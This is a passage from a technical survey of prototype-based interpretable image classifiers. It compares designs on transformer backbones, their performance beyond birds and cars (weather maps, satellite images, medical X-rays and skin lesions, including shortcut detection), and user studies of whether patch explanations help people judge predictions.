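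An additional loss makes the local prototypes more compact. It fits a two-dimensional bell curve to each prototype's similarity map and penalises curves that are too wide. It also penalises prototypes of the same class whose curves are centred too close together, so that one can match the head and another the feet.

In the published examples, the heat maps fall on heads, bellies and feet, and accuracy is 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than for the ordinary transformers. But part of the decision comes from the class token, which has no location in the image. In one example, the local branch misclassifies a scissor-tailed flycatcher as another bird and the global branch corrects the error, so the patches in that explanation are evidence for the wrong answer.

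ProtoPFormer also leaves out projection, again because projection lowered accuracy. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) that without projection its prototypes are arbitrary vectors, since the nearest training patch may be far from the prototype it illustrates. The drop in accuracy supports this objection, because projection would have changed little if the prototypes had already been close to real patches.

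### Building a prototype from four small patches

Ma and colleagues' own design, ProtoViT, keeps projection and changes how the matching works. A transformer's 14 by 14 grid is finer than ProtoPNet's 7 by 7, so each ProtoViT prototype consists of four vectors, called sub-prototypes, which together cover the same area as one ProtoPNet patch. Ma and colleagues consider Deformable ProtoPNet's fractional shifts unsuitable for separate tokens, so ProtoViT matches whole tokens instead:

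1. Compute the cosine similarity between every sub-prototype and every patch token.
2. Match the pair with the highest similarity, and remove both from the search.
3. Block all tokens that are more than one position away from the token just matched, counting diagonals as adjacent.
4. Repeat until every sub-prototype has a token.

The method is greedy because step 2 takes the best pair available and never revises the choice. Step 3, the adjacency mask, keeps the four patches together but lets them form a line or a bend, which suits a tail better than a fixed square does. Without the mask, one prototype matched partly to a least tern's slim beak and partly to its slim feet.

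Some features need fewer than four patches, so training can switch sub-prototypes off. With K sub-prototypes, the similarity is

s = (K / Σ_k a_k) · Σ_k a_k · cos(z_k, p_k)

where z_k is the token matched to sub-prototype p_k, and a_k is 1 if that sub-prototype is on and 0 if it is off. For example, three active sub-prototypes with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 2.4, and the first factor scales this to 3.2 out of a possible 4. A coherence loss also penalises the least similar pair of sub-prototypes within each prototype. Without this loss, one prototype combined a warbler's wing with its belly.

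ProtoViT also subtracts the class token from every patch token before matching. Ma and colleagues hoped this would bring out what is distinctive about each location, but it also gives every token a component that depends on the whole image. They measured the effect of each choice on bird images, using DeiT-Small. Location change is the share of the box that moves when an optimiser alters pixels outside it.

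| Class token subtracted | Coherence loss | Adjacency mask | Accuracy | Location change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 84.3% | 31.0% |
| Yes | No | No | 85.5% | 35.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 85.1% | 33.0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 85.5% | 31.7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 84.1% | 17.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 85.4% | 21.7% |

The coherence loss and the mask have little effect separately, but together they reduce the location change by 14 points. Subtracting the class token adds about a point of accuracy but makes the boxes less stable. Ma and colleagues chose the more accurate version, although the more stable one would have been better for a reader who relies on the boxes.

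ProtoViT's reported accuracy is higher than that of both ProtoPFormer and the ordinary transformers. The comparison is unreliable for birds because ProtoViT used photographs cropped to the bird, while the other figures come from Xue and colleagues, who used full photographs. With ResNet-34, cropping alone raised accuracy by about six points, which is more than ProtoViT's lead of at most 2.4 points over the ordinary transformers.

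### The same designs on a stronger backbone

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested five existing designs on DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. They trained each design with its official code. The table compares their consistency scores, which measure how reliably a prototype stays on one body part, with the earlier scores for ResNet-34. It also adds distinctiveness, which measures how little the prototype boxes for the correct species overlap on a test photograph. A score of 0 means that all the prototypes point to the same place.

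| Design | Consistency, ResNet-34 | Consistency, DINOv2-Base | Distinctiveness, DINOv2-Base | Accuracy, DINOv2-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 88.1% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 29.3 | 89.6 | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 58.6 | 81.9 | 90.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 70.6 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 90.1% |

With a vision transformer, ProtoPNet classifies birds far better than it did with a convolutional network, but almost none of its prototypes stay on one body part. On a given photograph, its five prototypes for the correct species fall in nearly the same place, and the published heat maps show them mostly off the bird. Its stability score is still 63.8, perhaps because a box that stays on the background contains no body parts before or after noise is added, and so counts as stable.

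These results indicate that a transformer makes it possible for a prototype to drift off the object, but that the training of the prototypes largely determines whether it does. ProtoPNet lost its consistency on DINOv2-Base, even though this is one of the backbones in which Schaffer and colleagues found the evidence on the object in 94.4% of images. TesNet and the design by Huang and colleagues kept their consistency on the same backbone. Both push the prototypes of a class towards being perpendicular to each other, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why their prototypes are more varied. The two columns of consistency scores come from different experiments with different numbers of prototypes, so small differences between them mean little, but the drops for ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet are too large to dismiss.

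### Prototypes from clustering

Zhu and colleagues' own design computes its prototypes by clustering rather than by minimising a classification loss. It first freezes the DINO backbone and separates object tokens from background tokens. It then sorts each species' object tokens into a few clusters, typically five, assigning every token to exactly one cluster and keeping the clusters about equal in size. Each prototype is a running average of the tokens in its cluster. Zhu and colleagues call these prototypes non-parametric because no optimiser adjusts them.

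Equal clusters prevent one prototype from claiming the whole bird. In the second stage, the prototypes stay fixed and training adjusts the features. It leaves the original backbone weights alone and inserts one new transformer block, which starts out passing its input through unchanged. A contrastive loss pulls each token towards its own prototype and away from the others of the same species. Zhu and colleagues tested what each element adds on birds:

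| Version | Accuracy | Consistency | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clustering constraints | 9.3% | 4.1 | 49.5 |
| Without separating the background | 64.3% | 28.4 | 92.7 |
| Without the second stage | 78.0% | 63.7 | 96.1 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 90.8% | 55.6 | 80.4 |
| Full design | 91.0% | 66.4 | 96.7 |

The third row is encouraging for frozen backbones. Clustering alone produced prototypes nearly as consistent as those of the full design and correctly classified 78% of the birds. Leaving out the contrastive loss lowered consistency by 11 points but had almost no effect on accuracy.

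Overall, the design is as consistent as the most consistent older design and has the most varied prototypes. The drawback is that each prototype is now the average of many patches. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with the nearest training patch, but unlike ProtoPNet's projection, this doesn't let people see exactly what the network compares.

### Large backbones left frozen

In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) argue that backbones trained to represent individual patches well should suit prototypes better than those trained only to classify whole images. Their design, ProtoFM, freezes such a backbone and trains a head of about one million parameters. Although the head is small, training it requires four losses besides the classification loss. These match two altered views of an image to the same prototypes, align the prototypes with the backbone's own similarities, keep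 different prototypes apart, and remove unimportant ones.

In October 2026, *DisParQ* went further and learned its 1,024 prototypes without class labels. It selects at most 16 for each image and assigns every grid position to exactly one of them. For each region, it also stores a code for how that region differs from its prototype, such as the type of a wheel. A small transformer then reconstructs the backbone's class token from the prototypes, their locations and these codes. A linear classifier on the reconstructed token reaches 83.2% on ImageNet and 89.4% on birds, compared with 83.4% and 90.4% on DINOv2's own class token.

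The description loses very little, but it is no longer a sum of similarities to training patches. Removing the codes for appearance lowered the score by 12.2 points, so knowing which parts are present and where they are is not enough. Because a transformer combines the parts, the contribution of each one can't be read from a table of weights. *DisParQ* estimates it by deleting the part and measuring the change in the logit. This is a post-hoc test, though a more direct one than a heat map.

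The repairs can be compared by what they add to ProtoPNet's recipe:

| Design | New components | New training | Changes the backbone's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPFormer | Global branch, background mask | Loss for compact, separate matches | Yes |
| ProtoViT | Greedy matching, adjacency mask, switches | Coherence loss, pruning stage | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Background separation, extra transformer block | Clustering stage, contrastive loss | No |
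| ProtoFM | Projection head, slowly updated copy of the prototypes | Four additional losses | No |
| *DisParQ* | Finer grid, appearance codes, decoder | Two stages of reconstruction | No |

Each design recovers most or all of the accuracy, but none attaches ProtoPNet's prototype layer unchanged. The newer methods are less tied to one backbone. *DisParQ* came within 2 points of the backbone's accuracy in six of seven configurations, including models trained on captioned images. But its parts were best with DINOv2, and a good result with one model doesn't carry over to related models. In DINOv2-Large, Schaffer and colleagues found that the evidence was on the object for most non-animal classes, but not for animals.

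### Is the evidence inside the box?

A box can land on the right body part even when the score depends on pixels elsewhere. Consistency and overlap with marked parts measure only where the box lands, and by those measures the repairs have largely worked. For example, *DisParQ*'s prototypes stayed on the same part across images more often than those of PIP-Net or ProtoQuant when all three used the same backbone and learned without labels.

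Evidence on the second is mixed. ProtoViT's location change of 21.7% is slightly better than ProtoPNet's on ResNet-34, but worse than TesNet's, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their design is not immune to misalignment. ProtoQuant allows a closer comparison, because Janusz and colleagues put the same head on both kinds of backbone:

| ProtoQuant's backbone | Location change | Loss of similarity score |
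|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny (convolutional) | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 20.3% | 0.07% |

On the transformer, the boxes move almost twice as far while the scores barely change. Janusz and colleagues blame this on drawing the boxes inaccurately. Another possible reason is that several tokens carry nearly the same information, so a tiny disturbance is enough to change which one matches best. The score would then be reliable, but the box's position would be close to arbitrary.

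ProtoViT draws its boxes exactly around the matched squares, without enlarging a coarse map, so inaccurate drawing can't explain its location change. Its accuracy also fell by 82 points when the backbone had to process each region alone. Part of that loss may come from the network never having seen such cut-out regions in training, but it should have kept much more of its accuracy if its evidence lay mainly inside the boxes.

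## Why does the method work on birds and cars and struggle elsewhere?

Most of the results so far, whatever the backbone, come from photographs of birds and cars. Both suit the method for the same reasons. Each photograph shows one main object and has one correct label. Within each domain, the classes have the same parts but differ in small local details, such as the colour of a throat or the shape of a headlight. Researchers also often crop the photographs to the object.

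ProtoPNet is trained with a cluster cost, which works best when photographs of the same class contain similar parts, and a separation cost, which treats a patch typical of one class as evidence against every other class. The network also keeps only the best match for each prototype, which suits a small mark that appears in one place.

When the conditions don't hold, a prototype network can fail in three ways, and each has to be tested for separately. It can be less accurate than an ordinary network. It can be accurate but have prototypes that mean nothing to people. For example, a ProtoPNet on DINOv2 classified 88.2% of birds correctly, but hardly any of its prototypes consistently matched one body part. Or it can need a retrained backbone to get both good accuracy and good prototypes, so it can't explain a classifier already in use.

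### Full photographs and dogs

Without the crop, a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone is 6.8 points less accurate on birds, but an ordinary network loses almost as much. These results for the same backbone come from several papers:

| Photographs | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, cropped | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| Birds, full photographs | 72.4% | 76.0% | −3.6 |
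| Stanford Dogs | 76.1% | 84.5% | −8.4 |

Removing the crop widens the gap by only half a point. Both kinds of network have to find the bird before they can classify it, and finding it seems about equally hard for both.

On dogs, ProtoPNet is more than eight points behind. The gap is about the same with a DenseNet-121 backbone, where ProtoPNet scores 75.4% against 84.1%. One possible reason is that dogs of the same breed differ in age, pose and colour, so the cluster cost pulls together patches that have little in common.

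Pretraining makes this gap hard to interpret. Stanford Dogs is drawn from ImageNet, so a pretrained backbone may already have learned the breeds, possibly from the test photographs. An ordinary network can keep most of that knowledge, while ProtoPNet's joint training rearranges the features. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much pretraining each network preserves. The comparison is also fair only if both networks started from the same pretrained weights, and the accuracies alone don't show whether they did.

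Prototypes can work on dogs. InfoDisent, which leaves the backbone frozen, lost less than a point on the same dataset. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and reached 92.0% with 172 prototypes, although they give no figure for an ordinary network for comparison. ProtoPNet's training is therefore a more likely cause of the loss than the photographs.

### A thousand unlike classes

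ProtoPNet gives every class the same number of prototypes, which makes sense for bird species because they share parts such as a head, a belly and wings. ImageNet classes have no such shared set of parts, so a fixed number suits some classes much better than others. A thatched roof is mostly one texture, so ten prototypes of it would probably all show straw. A class whose members look very different from one another may need more than ten.

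The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. With ten prototypes for each of its 1,000 classes, ImageNet needs 10,000 prototypes, and comparing them with 49 latent patches means calculating 490,000 distances for every photograph. The classification head has almost ten million weights between prototypes and classes they don't belong to. Tan and colleagues showed that training at this scale is possible by training ProtoPNet on ImageNet.

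The separation cost, which pushes latent patches away from the nearest wrong-class prototype, causes a different problem. Among birds, this often means separating two similar heads, which the task requires. On ImageNet, many classes share wheels, grass, fur or human hands, so the nearest of the 9,990 wrong-class prototypes may well show the same thing as the patch. If one wheel belongs to a half-track and another to a tractor, training pushes them apart even when they look alike to people. The separation cost does little for a mushroom and a half-track, since an ordinary backbone already separates them easily.

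This account follows from the formula, but the evidence for it is still indirect. Tan and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet that was about ten points behind the ordinary network, though they had hardly tuned it. Training ProtoPNet on ImageNet without the separation cost would test the account.

PIP-Net does not fix the number of prototypes per class or use a separation cost. Nauta and colleagues tested it in 2023 on PartImageNet, which covers 158 ImageNet classes. It reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary network with the same ConvNeXt backbone, and they left further tuning to future work. It used only 262 prototypes, fewer than two per class on average.

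These prototypes still had a consistent meaning. On average, 92% of the patches in which a prototype appeared overlapped with the same marked object part. Any overlap counts in this test, which makes it easier than the bird test, where the centre of the part must lie inside the patch. But it also includes every patch in which the prototype was clearly present, not just the ten best, which makes it harder. PIP-Net therefore lost accuracy on these classes while its prototypes stayed readable, the opposite of what happened to ProtoPNet on DINOv2.

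Later heads for frozen backbones, such as SIDE, lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on all thousand ImageNet classes. The variety of ImageNet is therefore a problem for ProtoPNet's training objective more than for explanations by training patches in general.

### Weather maps, where position matters

ProtoPNet ignores where in the image a match lies, which suits birds because a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph. On a weather map, every grid position is a fixed place on Earth. The Madden–Julian oscillation, for example, is a pattern of tropical storm clouds that moves east over the Indian and Pacific Oceans, and meteorologists divide it into eight phases according to where the clouds are. A network that ignores position would have trouble telling one phase from the next.

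*This Looks Like That There* (Barnes, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) adds position to ProtoPNet. Each prototype gets its own grid of learned weights ω, which multiply its similarities before the network looks for the best match:

s[h, w] = ω[h, w] · log((d²[h, w] + 1) / (d²[h, w] + ε))

A match at a position with a zero or negative weight can't outscore a match at a position with a positive weight. A prototype of storm clouds can therefore count over the Indian Ocean but not over the Pacific. An explanation shows the patch with a map of the weights, so people can see where the pattern matters.

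Barnes and colleagues tested this design on artificial pressure maps and on real data for the oscillation. They report that using position greatly improved accuracy in both cases, and that the network can be nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. The change is small, but the network has to be trained with it, and the designer has to know that position matters.

### Several measurements in one image

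People see the three colour values of each pixel in a photograph as one colour. Scientific images often stack measurements that people would rather look at separately, such as cloud cover and wind. Each ProtoPNet prototype covers all of these measurements at once, so when a prototype matches, the reader can't tell whether the clouds or the wind caused the match.

In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) give each measurement its own prototypes. The same backbone processes every measurement separately, and the classification head adds up the evidence from all of them. They first tested the idea on artificial images made of three layers of handwritten digits. The first layer is irrelevant. The correct label is the digit in the second layer if the digits in the second and third layers are on the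 right, and the digit in the third layer if they are on the left.

| Network | Accuracy on layered digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.7% |
| Prototypes that cover all layers together | 68.5% |
| Separate prototypes for each layer | 97.8% |

A shared prototype does badly here because the deciding digit appears next to irrelevant ones. An image with the label 2 can have any of ten digits in the first layer and any of five in the third, so there are 50 combinations. A backbone could learn to ignore the irrelevant layers, and the ordinary network's backbone evidently did, but the model with joint prototypes had not learned to do so after the same number of training passes. Narayanan and Bergen designed the task to require separate layers, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

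With real data the differences are much smaller. On the Madden–Julian oscillation, separate prototypes classified 55.3% of days correctly, against 51.5% for joint prototypes and 52.5% for an ordinary network. All three results look poor partly because the oscillation is a continuous cycle with somewhat arbitrary boundaries between its phases. If a neighbouring phase also counts as correct, the separate prototypes reach 80.5%.

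The explanations improved more than the accuracy did. For one day in the third phase, the strongest evidence was a cloud pattern over the Indian Ocean from 30 March 2014, and the next strongest was a wind pattern over the Pacific from a different day. A joint prototype could not have combined these, because it has to take both patterns from the same day and place. The wind prototype came from a day in the fourth phase, which makes sense in a continuous cycle. But it conflicts with the separation cost, which treats neighbouring phases as entirely different classes.

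### Satellite images and a frozen backbone

Narayanan and Bergen also tested their design on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images each labelled with one of ten kinds of land use, such as forest, river or industrial buildings. Each image has 13 spectral bands, most of them outside visible light. They left out the location weights because position within the frame doesn't affect the label.

They also trained a backbone separately as an ordinary land-use classifier, then added prototypes to it, once with the backbone frozen and once with further training.

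| Network | Accuracy on EuroSAT |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.5% |
| Joint prototypes for all bands | 93.2% |
| Separate prototypes, trained together with the backbone | 92.6% |
| Separate prototypes, pretrained backbone, further training | 91.7% |
| Separate prototypes, pretrained backbone, frozen | 87.0% |

The second row is evidence that the method doesn't always fail outside birds and cars. ProtoPNet-style prototypes lost only 1.3 points on images with no central object or common parts. Separating the bands lowered the score by another 0.6 points, but it shows which wavelengths the network uses. For rivers, the best matches came from a short-wave infrared band, in which water is easy to distinguish. This helps a specialist more than a layperson, who wouldn't know what a river should look like in infrared.

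The patches are also larger than in ProtoPNet, because the feature map has only 2 by 2 positions and each one corresponds to at least a quarter of the scene. This is reasonable for land use, since a forest looks much the same throughout, but it makes the explanation less like a comparison of parts.

Narayanan and Bergen conclude from the last two rows that people can add prototypes to a pretrained network with similar accuracy. That is fair if the backbone keeps training, since accuracy is then within a point of training everything jointly. With a frozen backbone, accuracy is 5.6 points below joint training and 7.5 points below the ordinary network, which makes about 400 fewer mistakes on the roughly 5,600 test images. The frozen backbone had already learned to classify these images, so its features held the relevant information, but evidently in a form that comparisons with prototypes could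 not fully use.

This result isolates the need to retrain better than most results do, because the images and the design stay the same. But it comes from one small backbone with four convolutional layers. Several heads for large pretrained backbones lost far less, so the size of the loss may not carry over to large backbones.

### Bones and skin

Some medical images resemble the bird photographs. An ankle X-ray shows one joint with the same bones every time, and a fracture is often a small local detail. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on two public datasets and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital, with two classes in each task.

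| Images | Accuracy | Healthy or benign images recognised | Abnormal images recognised | Prototypes found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 94.1% | 97.7% | 67.0% | 13.8 |
| Bone X-rays, various body parts | 82.1% | 91.3% | 72.0% | 7.6 |
| Hip X-rays | 94.0% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 7.4 |
| Ankle X-rays | 77.3% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 2.5 |

PIP-Net classified 94.1% of the skin lesions correctly, but most of them are benign, and a program that always answered "benign" would score 88.3%. PIP-Net missed about 119 of the 361 malignant lesions. The hip and ankle results include no comparison with an ordinary network, so they don't show whether the prototypes reduced accuracy.

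A trauma surgeon helped compare the hip and ankle prototypes with medical knowledge. One ankle prototype reliably marked breaks in the fibula, the outer bone of the lower leg, and corresponded to the most common type in a standard classification of ankle fractures, even though the training labels indicated only whether there was a fracture. Most prototypes marked medically relevant areas, but a few with low weights marked soft tissue with no obvious connection to a fracture.

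The hip prototypes are harder to judge. The most important one for "fracture" always marked the place where the thigh bone meets the socket, although the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it may respond to signs of arthritis, which, like hip fractures, become more common with age. Although the prototype is consistent, a doctor can't be sure what it responds to.

### Shortcuts that patches can reveal

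A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the disease in the dataset but has no medical connection with it. In the skin images, about half of the benign lesions were photographed next to a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones were. PIP-Net learned 43 prototypes related to these patches. The researchers tested how much it relied on the patches by pasting them into images of malignant lesions, then removed the 43 prototypes' influence by setting their weights to zero.

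| Malignant lesions recognised | Original PIP-Net | After disabling the patch prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| With a coloured patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

A patch beside the lesion was enough to make PIP-Net classify most cancers as benign. Switching off the weights tied to such patches reversed nearly all of this effect without retraining, and accuracy on the full test set fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%. The same repair is not available for an ordinary network, which has no comparable list of weights to switch off.

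However, Nauta and colleagues already knew about the coloured patches and used existing outlines of them to find the related prototypes. The hip X-rays are better evidence that prototypes can reveal an unknown problem. The researchers looked through the prototypes and noticed that 20 of the 42 for "fracture" appeared only in one X-ray view. Hospital staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and immobile patients are much more likely to have a broken hip.

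Disabling those prototypes exposed the shortcut but didn't repair the classifier. For about half of the images in that view, both class scores dropped to zero, which means PIP-Net had found no other evidence. The prototypes also revealed casts and splints that should not have been in the ankle dataset, and an X-ray labelled "normal" that showed metal in a hand.

These shortcuts were all visible and confined to one place or one type of view. Patches would not reveal a difference that people can't see, such as the JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet. Prototypes also aren't always needed to find a shortcut. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) shows a chest X-ray in which a network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM and two other heat-map methods highlighted the chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung.

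Another approach prevents such shortcuts during training. *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (2024) uses extra information from people without medical expertise to keep the prototypes inside the lesion. This version had the best overall results in the study, and its prototypes did not represent anything outside the lesion. The approach can't establish whether a pattern inside the lesion is medically meaningful, which the paper leaves to future work with doctors.

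### Why chest X-rays are harder

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and some of them have no clear edges. Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on CheXpert, which has 223,414 chest X-rays and 14 possible labels, using the default settings of the published code. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the finding a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

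| Network | Average AUROC over 14 labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network (EfficientNetV2-S) | 0.911 |
| MedicalPatchNet | 0.902 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.502 |

ProtoPNet learned practically nothing. PIP-Net gave usable results for only two labels, "no finding" (AUROC 0.837) and "support devices", such as tubes (AUROC 0.613).

Wienholt and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they present as hypotheses:

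- An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together. The separation cost treats evidence for one as evidence against the other, and PIP-Net's training also favours a single winning label.
- Some findings are spread over a large area or depend on the shape of the whole chest, while both networks keep only the best match for each prototype.
- Some labels are rare, so a fixed number of prototypes may not find enough typical patches.

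MedicalPatchNet, their own design, helps test the second of these, although it isn't a prototype network. It cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each one independently, and averages the logits. It nearly matches the ordinary network on every finding except pneumonia, even though no square contains a whole heart. This suggests that local evidence is enough for most findings when the network can combine it across the whole image, though keeping only the best match may still be a mistake. Pneumonia seems to need a wider view, since its AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.906 when the squares were four times as wide.

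But none of this explains ProtoPNet's AUROC of only 0.489 for support devices, which are often compact, clearly visible objects that a prototype should capture. A score that low suggests a breakdown in training more than a limit of the method. PIP-Net's results also look suspicious, because the published table lists zero for every measure, including accuracy, on the other twelve labels. A network that always gave the same answer would have an AUROC of 0.5 and would be right on some images, so the zeros probably stand for missing results.

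The experiment shows that people can't simply apply the published code to chest X-rays, but prototypes may still be useful there. The 2021 review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* describes XProtoNet, which lets the area of comparison vary in size, while ProtoPNet keeps it fixed. According to the review, XProtoNet achieved the best results of its time on a public dataset with 14 chest diseases. Wienholt and colleagues could not include it because its code was not public.

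Designs for mammograms also use information from the whole image. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes BRAIxProtoPNet++, which trains a ProtoPNet to imitate a second network that classifies the entire mammogram. It also takes each prototype from a different training image to make the prototypes more varied. The second network may improve accuracy, but the reader can see only as much of what it learned as the prototypes show.

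### Images unlike anything in training

A classifier in use will eventually receive an image that belongs to none of its classes. PIP-Net should be able to detect such an image from its near-zero class scores. In the original tests by Nauta and colleagues, networks trained on birds, cars or pets wrongly accepted at most 12.9% of the photographs from the other two datasets.

Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this ability with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. On average, these networks treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, even with more favourable thresholds than in the original tests, and they never abstained.

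This result shows that the ability to reject irrelevant images may disappear in medicine, where a confident answer to such an image could do real harm. A bird should be among the easiest images for a skin or X-ray classifier to reject. The result doesn't prove the original figures wrong, because the training images were different.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. In the PIP-Net for 200 bird species, 99.3% of the weights are zero, which leaves about five prototypes for each species. In the 2023 PIP-Net for skin lesions, 92.3% of the weights are zero, but with only two classes, each has about 59 prototypes. If the networks that Baniecki and Biecek trained were similar, an unfamiliar image had many more chances to activate a prototype that counted towards a class. The softmax adds to the problem because its outputs at each grid position sum to 1 across the channels, whatever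 the image shows.

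## Do patch explanations help people judge the model?

Prototypes helped researchers discover that a hip X-ray classifier relied on one type of view, but the researchers could go through all the prototypes and ask hospital staff about them. A typical user sees one prediction and its explanation, and has to decide whether to trust the prediction.

Most user studies of patch explanations use one of two tasks:

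- **Judging a prediction.** Participants see a photograph with the explanation for the model's answer, and decide whether the answer is right.
- **Telling two classes apart.** Participants see explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes, without the scores, and decide which class the model chose.

Someone could do well at the second task by working out what the model predicted, and still be unable to tell whether the prediction was correct.

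### The HIVE studies

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each study tested one explanation method on one task. For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they used photographs of birds, which few people can identify by sight, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

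After pilot tests, they also simplified the explanations by leaving out most of ProtoPNet's technical details, including the similarity scores, and showing mainly the matched patches. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took participants 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 minutes for Grad-CAM.

These are the results for judging a single prediction on birds:

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted |
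|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 32.8% | 67.2% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations still helped somewhat, since participants accepted correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was only 5.2 points for Grad-CAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree. But ProtoPNet's advantage may not come from the patches, because the difference was also 18 points for BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions and has built-in heat maps.

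In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would give 25%. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they were right 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM's heat maps, 54.5% with ProtoPNet's patches, 45.6% with BagNet's heat maps and 33.8% with ProtoTree's patches, so neither kind of explanation was consistently better. When the model was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about chance. Kim and colleagues give no such figure for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so this task doesn't show whether patches help people find the right class when the model is wrong.

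ProtoTree's poor results don't seem to come from confusion about decision trees. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree. In another version of the study, participants looked for the first step in ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with, and their judgements were still no better than chance.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had practically no relationship with the network's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and neither differed significantly from zero. The ProtoPNet result is weak evidence, because the reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points for each correlation, but it fits the experiments with compressed photographs and car parts, in which the network's similarity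 scores also differed from how a person would judge similarity.

Davoodi and colleagues argue that HIVE's design doesn't suit prototype networks, because people give unreliable answers when rating vague qualities on a fine scale and because hiding the similarity scores changes the explanation. The second objection is important because ProtoPNet's boxes don't show how close a match is. Participants might have rejected more wrong predictions if they had seen the scores, but the pilot tests suggest that the full explanation would have overwhelmed many of them.

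Participants valued explanations even though they had limited success using them. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving. They rated their understanding of the method slightly lower after learning how well they had done.

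### Confirmation bias and other readings

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already has in mind. The task makes this easy because participants see an answer with the patches that support it, but nothing that supports a rival answer.

A general habit of saying "correct" could produce the same pattern. Someone who ignored the explanations and accepted 70% of all predictions would accept 70% of the correct ones and reject 30% of the wrong ones, which is close to the Grad-CAM result. Such a habit might come from politeness or a belief that computers are usually right. HIVE can't distinguish this habit from confirmation bias because no group judged predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues left out that group because participants with neither species names nor explanations would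 have had no basis for judging.

Some explanations for wrong predictions may also look convincing because the patches really are similar, since a network is most likely to confuse species that resemble each other. A participant who sees a sparrow's head matched with the head of a very similar sparrow can't tell that another species would have matched even better.

If the problem is confirmation bias, or that the explanation leaves out competing classes, showing the evidence for the second-best class should help. If people accept most predictions whatever they see, telling them how often the model is wrong would help more.

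### Explanations on pretrained networks

Two studies repeated the judging task with methods for pretrained networks. Struski and colleagues tested InfoDisent in 2024, and Borycki and colleagues tested EPIC in 2025. Both recruited 60 participants per dataset through the website Clickworker and gave each participant 20 questions. The last column of the table below is the acceptance rate for correct predictions minus the rate for wrong ones, so a higher number means people were better at telling the two apart.

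| Explanation and dataset | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 42.7% | +23.4 |
| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 29.4% | −9.5 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 55.3% | +15.5 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 44.7% | +8.4 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet (from HIVE) | 70.8% | 44.8% | +15.6 |

On bird images, participants who saw EPIC's explanations accepted 70.6% of the wrong predictions but only 61.1% of the correct ones, which is worse than random guessing. Borycki and colleagues describe the difficulty of recognizing wrong predictions as consistent with earlier findings, but in the HIVE results people accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones. EPIC's guarantee of unchanged logits doesn't help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, because it applies equally to both.

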